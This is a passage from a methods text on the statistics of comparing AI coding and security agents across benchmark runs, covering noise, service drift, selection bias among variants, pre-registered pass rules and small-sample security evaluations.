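A cross-run estimate is a gain calculated from runs that nobody planned as a comparison. Developers often rely on these estimates because old scores are free, while running two arms many times in one session costs money. Many of the runs are hosted, meaning they use a model endpoint or scoring service whose hardware, load and software the evaluator doesn't control.

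The simplest cross-run estimate is the difference between two scores, such as two entries on a leaderboard. A developer may also compare the score of an agent's new version with the score the old version got last month. Some teams add up the gains from several components, each measured in its own pair of runs. Others multiply a success rate from one run by a speed or a count from another.

### How the errors combine

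If only luck differs between two runs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s√2, where s is the run-to-run standard deviation. On SWE-bench Verified, s is typically 1.5 points, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.1 points.

Adding measured gains together increases the noise. Suppose a team reports that a new prompt, a search tool, a longer time limit and a retry step each gained two points, each in its own pair of single runs. If one run's score has a standard deviation of s, the sum of m separate differences has a standard deviation of s√(2m). With s = 1.5 points, the total gain of eight points has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √8 = 4.2 points. If the team reused one baseline run for all four differences, that run's error is counted four times with the same sign, and the standard deviation rises to s√(m² + m), or 6.7 points.

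With eight runs, the team could instead run the original agent four times and the agent with all four changes four times. The difference between the two average scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/4) = 1.1 points. This design also measures the combined gain directly, which is useful because the separate gains may not sum to it. For example, if the search tool and the retry step each fix the same ten failed tasks out of 500, each adds two points alone, and using both also adds only two points.

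Developers often improve an agent in steps and run each version once. Suppose three successive versions all have a true score of 50%, but the middle one scores 53% by chance while the others score 50%. The first change then appears to gain three points and the second to lose three. These errors cancel when the developer adds the steps, since the total depends only on the first and last runs. A chain of single runs can therefore give a fair estimate of the total gain but misleading estimates for the individual changes. The errors don't cancel if the developer counts only the steps that looked like gains.

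When an estimate is the product of several measurements, their relative errors combine. Suppose a company knows from a speed test that an agent makes 100 attempts an hour, from a benchmark that it solves 20% of them, and from a pilot that reviewers accept half of its solutions. The estimate is then 10 accepted solutions an hour. If each factor has an independent error of 10%, the product has an error of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 17%. The ratio between two agents estimated this way has an error of about 24%, so one could easily look 20% better than the other by chance. If all three factors are 10% too high for the same reason, the product is 33% too high.

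The factors may also depend on each other. Nguyen's small Gemma agent, E4B, took 45 seconds on average when it solved a task and 84 when it failed. A speed measured on easy tasks would therefore be too high for hard ones, and multiplying it by a success rate from hard tasks would overstate the agent's output.

### New arms and old baselines

In Nguyen's matched comparison, the modified E4B agent led the baseline by 4.1 points, or 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise. The same baseline had scored slightly better in an earlier session, and against that score the lead would have been 2.9 points, or 2.0 standard deviations. A developer who could choose between the two baseline scores after seeing the results could report either gain.

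Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two GLM models, running the smaller one the day before the larger one. The standard error of the larger model's gain doesn't include any difference between the two days. To explain the whole gain, a change in the service overnight would have had to shift scores by almost the standard deviation of a single run. That seems unlikely, though these runs can't rule it out. The agent pi also gained more from the larger model than the other two agents did. An overnight change is less of a problem for that finding, because a shift that affected all three agents equally would cancel.

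The risk is greater when the old baseline comes from another organisation. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two new coding models mostly with rival developers' own published scores. The developer ran the new models in its own agent program, with up to 500 steps per task, and had repaired some task environments and tests. The score differences therefore reflect agent programs, computing resources and possibly task repairs as well as the models, although using published scores avoids handicapping a rival with an unfamiliar setup. The report also warns of large swings in single-trial scores.

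Benchmarks change as well. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares the scores of 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version 2.1. The two sets of scores followed the line

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. An equally capable rival tested only on version 2.1 would therefore appear 4.5 points better. Subtracting 4.5 points isn't a reliable correction, because the agents benefited unevenly. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above the line and climbed three places, although some of that could be run-to-run noise.

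Terminal-Bench 4.0 also removed saturated tasks, those that agents already solve reliably. Removing them lowers scores. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and the maintainers remove 20 that it always solves, its score falls from 80% to 75%.

### Drift

An unchanged arm's expected score may differ between sessions because the service or machines have changed. Replays within one session can't reveal this drift because they all share that session's conditions.

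Suppose the effects of different sessions have a standard deviation of t, and each arm gets n runs in a session of its own. The variance of the difference between the arms' averages is then

2t² + 2s²/n

More replays shrink only the second term. The first term disappears if both arms share a session and its conditions affect them equally. The table uses s = 1.5 points and an illustrative value of t = 1 point.

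| Runs per arm | Both arms in one session, points | Arms in different sessions, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |

A developer who ignores drift will think ten runs per arm have reduced the standard deviation to 0.7 points when it is really 1.6. A test at the 5% level would then find a significant difference between two identical arms about 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for one run per arm. Extra replays make the problem worse because they narrow the reported interval around a difference that comes from the sessions.

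There is little evidence on how large t is for hosted agents. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because a busy service responds more slowly, but has not measured the effect.

### What changes between hosted runs

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but the endpoint determined which build of each model was served, and they have no record of which builds those were. A hosted model's build, load and request routing can change at any time, so the measured variation includes the effects of any such changes during the study.

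The evaluator may not control the sampling settings. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) requested a temperature of 0 for every model, but the endpoints for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting, so those two models ran at their providers' defaults. The study also ran the open model Llama-3.3-70B through two providers, one using 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit. The model scored zero on both. This suggests that neither provider alone caused the failure, but we can't tell from a model that always fails whether the choice of provider would affect a more capable agent.

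A slow service can also lower the score of an agent with a time limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, installing software, waiting for the model and retrying failed requests all use up time meant for solving the task. The service therefore needs enough capacity for all the tasks running in parallel. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as building the game Doom for MIPS processors, that agents solved reliably once they had enough time and memory.

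Two evaluators can enforce the same written limit differently. The agent works on each task in a container, which is an isolated environment. The software that runs the container has one setting for the memory it guarantees and another for the amount at which it stops the container. Anthropic initially set both to the amount that Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated such spikes.

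Anthropic then tested six levels of resources with the same Claude model, agent program and tasks. With strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, but the solve rate didn't change significantly, since most of the attempts saved from these errors still failed to solve the task. Removing the limits cut the errors to 0.5% and raised the solve rate by almost four percentage points from there. The additional resources let agents use approaches that were impossible before. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up all the memory under tight limits. Other models write the calculation themselves and don't need the extra memory, so changing the limits can change how the models rank.

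Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the solve rate by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts each. If those agents were as noisy as typical agents on SWE-bench Verified, the difference would have a standard deviation of about one point. The 1.54-point gain is weak evidence by itself, although scores rose at every step as memory increased. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and matched. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but differences in setup can also produce larger gaps, as the six-point effect on Terminal-Bench shows.

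A small test cannot easily rule out hardware differences as a cause. Nguyen ran the unchanged E4B baseline on the same 24 tasks using both the competition's type of hosted machine and a local workstation. It solved four tasks in each of two hosted runs and between two and five in the local runs. These results rule out a very large difference between the machines, but every interval for the difference was more than 33 points wide.

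Prompts can also differ when the agent's files are identical. In Nguyen's first local setup, the agent framework labelled tool results differently from the competition's scorer because the model's name contained "gemma4". Other versions of the framework use different rules, so a routine update could change an agent's prompts without causing an error. Nguyen detected the mismatch by rebuilding the prompts and comparing their token counts with the server's. The mismatch was not apparent from the scores, because the faulty setup solved three and five of 24 tasks and the hosted machine solved four and four. The label also had no significant effect in the later five-arm experiment.

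### The same patches on four types of machine

The effect of hardware is easier to isolate without an agent. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed fixed code from three benchmarks in which agents try to make software faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a known improvement that helps define success. The researchers ran 740 of these patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, all with the same number of virtual processors and amount of memory.

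| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Patch met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings were the steadiest. The standard deviation for a typical SWE-Perf task was 1.4 percentage points of running time, compared with 3.8 on GSO and 2.4 on SWE-fficiency. But the typical SWE-Perf patch hardly changed the running time, so a tiny shift in timing could turn an improvement into a slowdown. Most improvements on the other two benchmarks were far larger than the noise. GSO still lost many tasks under its own rule, which requires every selected test to stay correct and generally to run at least 1.2 times as fast.

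A patch with a 95% chance of passing each independent replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time, so a patch that fails this standard may still pass most of its replays. The counts do show that a timing from one machine is a poor baseline for a patch tested on another. To compare two agents' patches, an evaluator should time both patches and the original code on the same machine in the same session.

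In Nguyen's grading checks, by contrast, no verdict changed across machines or software versions. Those checks measured only whether tests passed, which depends much less on hardware than speed does.

### A 21-point gap

Large differences can also come from a poor comparison. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that collect records from a simulated trade-data service, which sometimes returns errors or duplicates. They wanted to know whether agents do worse when the service gets harder as they progress than when it has the same average difficulty throughout. An earlier result had shown a 21-point gap on the benchmark's automatic scorer.

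They now attribute that gap to three flaws in the earlier comparison, none of which relates to rising difficulty. The agent program influenced the result, the comparison used only one random seed, and a slow reasoning model was running under a limit on the number of steps.

The first new experiment by Zhang and colleagues used 20 matched pairs of seeds for each of three models and found no difference, with an interval of −0.7 to +0.7 points. But it measured only how many of the records an agent fetched. A model could affect that score only by choosing to skip a page after an error, and none did so in 120 attempts. The researchers therefore don't count the experiment as a well-powered null result.

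A second experiment followed the researchers' original plan more closely and used the benchmark's automatic scorer. The estimated effects were 0.5 points for Llama, 1.6 for Claude and 1.1 for GPT-5, and only the last was statistically significant. That effect disappeared when they compared the submitted records with the correct ones. This experiment is the better evidence against the 21-point effect because its scorer could have detected a gap that large, and the largest estimate was 1.6 points.

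### One hosted score a day

The Gemma competition, with its single daily score on 58 public tasks, shows how slowly hosted scores accumulate evidence. Entrants had submitted six unchanged sets of files for the 31B model a total of 29 times. From those scores, Nguyen calculates a standard deviation of 1.56 tasks, or 2.7 points. The difference between two submissions has a standard deviation of

1.56 × √2 / 58 = 3.8 points

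A gain of two tasks is 3.4 points, less than one standard deviation. By the planning formula in the previous section, detecting it with 80% power takes 15.7 × 1.56² / 2² = 9.6 submissions of each file, or about ten. At one submission a day, the comparison takes twenty days. Detecting a one-task gain would take about 39 submissions of each file, or eleven weeks.

These figures are approximate because 29 scores don't determine the standard deviation precisely. Detecting a two-task gain could plausibly take anywhere from 6 to 19 submissions per file. The noise of E4B submissions is unknown because no E4B file was scored more than once.

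Local tests are much faster. Nguyen's matched comparison of the two E4B agents took about three hours. Its run-to-run variance was about one seventh of the variance between two single hosted scores.

Nguyen has both local and hosted results for two pairs of agents. In both pairs, the agent that did better locally got the lower hosted score.

| Pair | Local result | Hosted score |
|---|---|---|
| 31B: two-part agent / public reference | 38 / 37 of 70 tasks | 0.12 / 0.18 |
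| E4B: modified agent / baseline | 118 / 97 of 512 attempts | 0.05 / 0.06 |

The first pair was practically tied in the local test, so there was no real order to reverse. The hosted difference of six points is about 1.6 standard deviations. Two submissions of the same file would differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

For the second pair, the hosted difference was one point. If E4B scores were as noisy as 31B scores, the better agent would get the lower hosted score about one time in seven, even if its local gain of 4.1 points carried over fully to the hidden tasks. If the agents in each pair were equally good on the hidden tasks, both orders would reverse about one time in four. The two reversals are therefore not evidence either way about whether local gains carry over.

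### The case for hosted scores

The one major advantage of hosted scores is that they come from the tasks and system that decide the competition. In the four cases where Nguyen could compare them, the hosted score was only 22% to 34% of the local solve rate. The local tasks may differ from the hidden ones in ways that also affect which agent is better, so even a precise local comparison with many replays can't settle which agent is better on the hidden tasks.

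A hosted run also tests the whole system, including its prompt format, hardware and time limits. A single submission can show that an agent fails to load or runs out of time. Nguyen recommends using single submissions to find such failures, not to decide which of two agents is better.

The same reasoning applies to a company choosing a hosted coding agent. Its engineers will experience the service's busy periods and model updates, so a test that removed all of that variation would be less relevant. But the company should run the test at several times and on several days to average out the variation, as Anthropic recommends for public coding benchmarks.

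Spreading runs across sessions can make their average much more precise. With the illustrative values above (s = 1.5 and t = 1), the average of ten runs in one session has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. One run in each of ten independent sessions reduces this to 0.6 points, because the average then includes ten session effects instead of one.

### Comparing arms across sessions

Sometimes an evaluator can't run both arms together. A competition may accept one submission a day, or a team may want to compare this month's agent with one from last spring. The comparison is more defensible if the evaluator runs the same unchanged arm in every session, because this control arm shows whether conditions have shifted.

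Nguyen ran the E4B baseline alongside every set of candidates. In three sessions on one set of 48 tasks, it succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of 96 attempts per session. These totals vary less than run-to-run noise alone would predict, so they show no sign of drift. But three sessions are too few to rule out session effects with a standard deviation of up to four points.

A control can also correct for drift. Suppose arm A ran alongside the control in May, and arm B ran alongside it in June. The evaluator calculates

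(B − control in June) − (A − control in May)

If each session raises or lowers all arms equally, the session effects cancel. But the corrected estimate has more run-to-run noise because it contains four averages instead of two. Its standard deviation is 2s/√n, where n is the number of runs behind each average. With s = 1.5 and ten runs per average, that is 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the uncorrected difference. With one run per average, it is 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 uncorrected. The correction helps only if t is larger than s/√n, so a single control run usually adds more noise than it removes.

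The control should also resemble the arms under test. A control that always finishes in a minute wouldn't reveal that a busy server had made slower agents run out of time.

As within a session, the order of the runs matters when conditions change gradually. Suppose changes in the competition's system raised every file's score by 0.1 points a day. A team that submitted its old file for ten days and its new one for the next ten would see a false gain of one point. Alternating the files daily would reduce this to 0.1 points. If the team tossed a coin to decide which file went first in each pair of days, the false gain would average zero.

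With repeated runs across several sessions, a statistical model can estimate the effects together:

score = arm effect + session effect + run-to-run noise

The mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend for abilities and question difficulties can include such a session term. The model can separate an arm's effect from its session's effect only if the sessions share arms. If A appears only in May and B only in June, with no control in common, no calculation can separate an improvement in the agent from a change in the service. The number of sessions also limits how well the model can estimate drift, so hundreds of attempts on two days still provide only two session effects.

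Sometimes an evaluator cannot run a control because the provider has withdrawn the old model. The evaluator can still report the difference, but its uncertainty should include drift, with t estimated from other arms that ran repeatedly on the same service. With t = 1, s = 1.5 and ten runs per arm, a three-point difference is 1.9 standard deviations from zero, compared with 4.5 if the uncertainty includes only variation between replays.

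## Choosing the best of several variants

Developers usually test several changes. A developer might write five new prompts, run them all alongside the current agent in one session, and keep the prompt with the highest score. Even under matched conditions, that score is probably too high, because picking the highest score favors prompts that got lucky. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

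### The leader of several equal arms

Suppose k variants are all exactly as good as the baseline. Each variant's score is then the same true score plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the leader is simply the variant with the largest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

expected lead = m_k × s

where m_k is the average of the largest of k draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The baseline has an error of its own, but this averages to zero and doesn't change the expected lead.

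Nguyen screened variants of the small E4B agent on 48 tasks, with two attempts per task. This gives each variant's score a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The last column uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for a single run on SWE-bench Verified.

| Equal variants tested | Expected lead with s = 2.1, points | Expected lead with s = 1.5, points |
|---|---|---|
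| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

A developer who tries ten useless prompts on SWE-bench Verified should therefore expect the best one to show a gain of 2.3 points. Four times as many attempts per arm would halve that figure. The table includes only run-to-run noise, but a variant can also lead because the screen's tasks happen to suit it.

### One low baseline lifts every lead

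In Nguyen's first screen, the baseline succeeded in 19 of 96 attempts and the five variants in 22, 22, 24, 24 and 25. All five beat the baseline, which looks like strong evidence that at least some of them were improvements, since five independent coin tosses all come up heads only 3% of the time.

The five leads aren't independent, though, because they share a baseline. If all six arms are equally good, the baseline will finish last one time in six, ignoring ties, and every variant will then appear to have gained. The baseline's total of 19 was its lowest in three screens on these tasks (the others were 21 and 20). Measured against the baseline's average of 20, the leader's gain falls from 6.2 to 5.2 points.

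The variants' totals also had a standard deviation of 1.3 successes, less than the 2.0 or so expected from run-to-run noise alone. The screen therefore gave little reason to prefer the leader to the other four.

When several variants are compared with the same baseline, the baseline should get more attempts than each variant. With five variants and a fixed total budget, the differences between the variants and the baseline are most precise when the baseline gets about √5, or 2.2, times as many attempts as each variant.

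### When the variants really differ

Picking the leader is more useful when some variants are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the formula to this case. Let u be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. On average, the leader's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by

overstatement = m_k × s² / √(u² + s²)

With five variants, u = 2 points and s = 2.1 points, the leading variant scores 3.4 points above the average variant but is really 1.6 points better. The developer has chosen well but would overstate the gain by 1.8 points. If u is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

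Repeated selection on the same questions can produce much larger errors. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions, which stayed the same throughout. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 selection questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the unseen ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

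On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions by topic, scores on the 16 questions used for selection rose by an average of 12.5 points, but accuracy on unseen questions ended 0.6 points lower. Hu and Tang didn't test agents or coding tasks, but a team that tunes an agent for weeks on the same few dozen tasks uses much the same procedure.

### Private submissions to a leaderboard

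Selection can also happen before a score is public. Chatbot Arena rates language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

Two identical copies of one model were submitted to test how much luck could affect the choice of the best variant. They received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Meta's variants presumably differed, so part of any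 advantage from choosing among them would be real.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one place and roughly 50 points for 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team recommends publishing every submitted score and limiting the number of private variants. Readers who don't know how many variants were tested can't estimate how much to subtract from the best one's score.

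### Three screens and three confirmations

Nguyen used screens only to pick a candidate. A separate confirmation on new tasks then decided whether the candidate was an improvement. Before each confirmation, Nguyen fixed the candidate, the tasks, the analysis and a pass rule, and nobody read the outcomes until the session had ended. To pass, a candidate had to meet these conditions:

1. It gains at least 3.45 points, equivalent to two of the 58 tasks on the competition's public leaderboard.
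2. The one-sided p-value from the bootstrap over repositories is at most 0.025.
3. At least three repositories show a gain, and the average gain stays positive whichever single repository is left out.
4. The agent takes at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline, and infrastructure errors don't increase.
5. No repository loses the equivalent of two or more tasks. (This condition applied only to the first candidate.)

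The first candidate used a changed prompt, the second edited files differently, and the third added a step carried out by a second agent.

| | Changed prompt | Changed file editing | Added agent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants in the screen | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Screen successes, candidate / baseline, of 96 | 25 / 19 | 22 / 21 | 25 / 20 |
| Lead in the screen, points | +6.2 | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| Chance of such a lead if all arms are equal | 9% | 59% | 10% |
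| Tasks and repositories in the confirmation | 72 and 18 | 128 and 19 | 128 and 19 |
| Confirmation successes, candidate / baseline | 62 / 63 of 288 | 101 / 103 of 512 | 118 / 97 of 512 |
| Gain on new tasks, points | −0.35 | −0.39 | +4.10 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0405 |
| Verdict | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The chances in the fourth row are approximate, and Nguyen calculated them after seeing the results. By these estimates, none of the three leads would be especially surprising in a screen where nothing had improved.

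Other early leads also disappeared. One change to file editing did best in a small pilot, solving 7 of 15 tasks, but then did worse than the baseline in its screen. With the larger 31B model, a two-part agent solved 20 of the first 30 tasks, while the public reference solved 17. On 40 new tasks, a revised version of the agent solved 19 and the reference solved 20.

Larger screens could rank the variants, but Nguyen estimates that they would need about 830 attempts per arm, more than any of the confirmations used. Nguyen advises keeping screens small, using them to eliminate broken variants, and putting the remaining effort into confirmations.

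### Why the third candidate failed

The third candidate is the modified E4B agent from the earlier matched A/B comparison. Its gain was 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, but it failed because its p-value was 0.0405 and the limit was 0.025. Both figures are correct, because the first applies to replays of the same 128 tasks and the second to other repositories. The gain varied widely among the 19 repositories in the test, which raises its standard error to about 2.1 points. For example, a change that only taught the agent one project's unusual test command would produce a gain in every replay of that project's tasks and none anywhere else.

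Another reason for caution is that Nguyen built the third candidate after seeing how the second did on the same 128 tasks. The p-value also isn't adjusted for testing three candidates. If three useless candidates were each tested independently, at least one would get a p-value of 0.0405 or lower about 12% of the time. Dividing the limit by three, a standard correction, would lower it to 0.0083.

The failure doesn't show that the candidate is useless either. Nguyen estimated beforehand that a candidate with a true gain of 3.45 points would pass only about half the time. The rate can't be higher under the first condition, because the measured gain is about as likely to fall below the true gain as above it.

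The next step is to test the candidate on fresh tasks, but few remain. Nguyen has used 479 of the 579 usable tasks. The other 100 come from only six repositories, and 68 of those come from a single repository. Another 216 tasks have appeared only in the five-arm experiment on prompt details, and could be used to test a candidate whose design doesn't draw on that experiment's results.

### How often the rule is wrong

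Nguyen simulated the pass rule before using it, on the 72-task panel and on a 200-task panel that includes it.

| Simulated change | Passes with 72 tasks | Passes with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.2% to 1.9% | 0% to 0.5% |
| No average effect, but breaks the agent in a fifth of repositories | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| No effect, and the worst tasks dropped after the results are known | 32% | 41% |
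| Gain of 5.2 points, spread evenly | about 60% | about 90% |
| Gain confined to four repositories | 16% | 25% |

A useless change passes less often than the nominal 2.5% because it must also meet the other conditions. The rule is much weaker at finding gains confined to a few repositories. For example, it will usually reject a change that helps only with projects that use a particular build tool. Rejecting that change is reasonable if the claim is about Python projects in general, but unhelpful for a team whose code uses that tool.

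Dropping tasks after seeing the results does by far the most damage, and an honest developer can do it. Suppose two identical agents each attempt 100 tasks once, and each solves eight that the other fails. The developer looks into the eight that only the "new" agent failed, finds flaky tests or failed downloads in five, and drops them. The new agent now leads by five tasks out of 95, or 5.3 percentage points. Every exclusion may be justified, but the tasks that only the new agent solved probably have similar defects that nobody looked for. Someone who can't see which agent solved a task should decide whether to exclude it.

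### Every task that any run solved

Selection can also happen task by task. A developer with several runs may credit the agent with every task solved in at least one run. This set is the union of the tasks solved in each run, and its size is the pass@k score when the runs are replays of one arm.

The 100-task agent from earlier sections always solves 10 tasks and solves each of another 30 half the time. One run solves 25 tasks on average. Two runs together solve an average of 32.5 different tasks, and six runs solve 39.5, although the agent never changes.

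The union of tasks solved by different arms grows in the same way. Six configurations of the 31B Gemma agent solved between 37 and 44 of 70 tasks each, and together they solved 50. Nguyen treats the six-task difference between the union and the best configuration as an inflated upper limit on what a program could gain by picking the right configuration for each task. Each configuration attempted each task only once, and six runs of a single configuration would also have a union larger than its best run.

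*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) examines how much specialised attack systems add to a plain coding agent using the same model. It tested general coding agents on the XBOW benchmark, 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications that each hide a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two runs. Only 59 tasks were solved in both runs, and 81 were solved at least once. The agent's score is therefore 57% if a task must be solved in both runs, 67% if the runs are averaged, and 78% if one success is enough.

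| Model | Plain agent, average of two runs | Plain agent, union of two runs | Specialised system, published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |

The unions slightly exceed both published scores, but they don't show that the specialised systems add nothing, because a second run of MAPTA would probably have solved some new tasks too. Dhakal and colleagues therefore use the single-run averages to estimate what each system adds, which gives gaps of 9.6 and 5.2 points. They warn that they didn't rerun either system, so differences in setup may account for part of these gaps.

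Combining the successes from several runs is useful in security testing, because a tester who finds the flag knows that the attack worked and can ignore the failed attempts. Users of coding agents usually have no such check. Two runs of the plain agent together found about as many vulnerabilities as one run of MAPTA, but they cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA.

### Adopting a change without claiming a gain

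A strict rule will reject some real improvements. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, of which 20 gain 5.2 points evenly across repositories and 80 have no effect. Based on Nguyen's simulations, the 72-task panel would pass about 12 of the good candidates and reject the other eight, while passing at most two of the useless ones. The 200-task panel would reject only two of the good candidates, but it would reject 15 if their gains were confined to four repositories. Under these assumptions, a pass is therefore strong evidence that a candidate is better, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

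Hu and Tang found that a strict acceptance rule can reduce real improvement. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, they required some of their loops to pass a one-sided sign test at the 5% level before accepting a new instruction. Two models ended with 7.4 and 12.3 points less real improvement under this rule than when the loop accepted every apparent gain. With 16 questions, the smallest set in the study, a new instruction passes the test only if the model answers at least five more questions correctly with it than with the old one, an apparent gain of 31 points. Choosing an instruction on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half also did no better than accepting every apparent gain.

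Those loops started from one-sentence instructions, where the first rewrite often brought a large improvement, so accepting too much did little harm. Later rewrites were mostly harmful. A sensible threshold therefore depends on what changes of this kind usually do. Let μ be their average true effect, u the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard error of the measured gain. For a single candidate, the rule that Hu and Tang describe is to adopt it if

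measured gain > −μ × e² / u²

If changes help as much as they hurt on average, their mean effect μ is zero, and the developer should adopt any variant that scores better. If changes hurt more than they help on average, μ is negative, and the developer should require a larger measured gain before adopting one.

Nguyen's third candidate gained 4.10 points with a standard error of about 2.1. Suppose, for illustration, that such changes lose one point on average and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The threshold is then 1.1 points, so the developer should adopt the candidate. Its expected true gain is

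−1 + (2² / (2² + 2.1²)) × (4.1 + 1) = 1.4 points

The developer has good reason to use the new agent but would be wrong to announce a gain of 4.1 points. If the true effects varied less than assumed, by only 1 point, the threshold would be 4.4 and the developer should keep the old agent.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, separates the same two problems. It points out that an inflated estimate does no harm to someone who only has to choose an arm, if the chosen arm really is the best. The estimate matters when someone uses its size, for example to decide whether a gain outweighs its drawbacks. Nguyen's third candidate took 10% longer than the baseline, which might be acceptable for a gain of four points but not for a gain of one.

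A developer can reasonably adopt an unconfirmed change if it costs little to run, is easy to reverse, and is unlikely to do serious harm. A competitor has to submit some version of their agent, and may as well submit the one that looks best. A company replacing an agent that hundreds of engineers rely on should wait for confirmation. In either case, the developer should record the change as unconfirmed and leave its apparent gain out of any total.

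Developers should rerun the adopted agent before comparing it with the next candidate. Luck probably raised its old score, so reusing that score could make a real improvement look like a loss.

A team can accept changes freely during development and still report an unbiased total gain if it sets some tasks aside to measure it. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to establish a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred questions.

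## Security benchmarks: few tasks and rare successes

In some security benchmarks, the agent tries to break into a practice system, while in others, people or programs attack the agent and try to make it do something harmful. Small score differences between agents are harder to detect on both kinds than on SWE-bench Verified. Experts have to build each realistic break-in task by hand, so a benchmark may contain only one or two. When the agent is the target, hundreds of attempts may all fail. Many attempts also reuse the same attack, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and attackers change their approach as they learn how the agent responds.

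### Whether an agent can succeed, and how often

A single genuine break-in proves that an agent can break into a site, however many other attempts failed. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* applies this standard to agents attacking ten practice websites, each with a hidden flag. On three of the sites, agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of attempts. The two security firms counted all three as solved because a real attacker could cheaply try again. With a 30% chance per attempt, an agent has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

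This standard can't rank two agents that both succeed occasionally. For that, an evaluator needs a rate or a cost.

| Question | Score that fits | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do this at all? | One verified success, reported with the number of attempts | A check that the success is genuine |
| Will it succeed within k attempts? | Share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) | The same k and the same limits for both arms |
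| How often does an attempt succeed? | Average success rate per attempt | Enough attempts and enough tasks |
| What does a success cost? | Cost per attempt divided by the success rate | Enough successes to estimate the rate |

Wiz Research and Irregular report the cost per success. An attempt cost around $2, so a success rate of 30% to 60% means about $3 to $7 per success. This figure is as uncertain as the success rate used to calculate it. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 60%, so the cost per success could be from $3 to $19.

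### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

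The completion rate appears to have doubled, from 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine completions were scattered at random over the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them 18.5% of the time. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed to complete 9 of its 10 attempts for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

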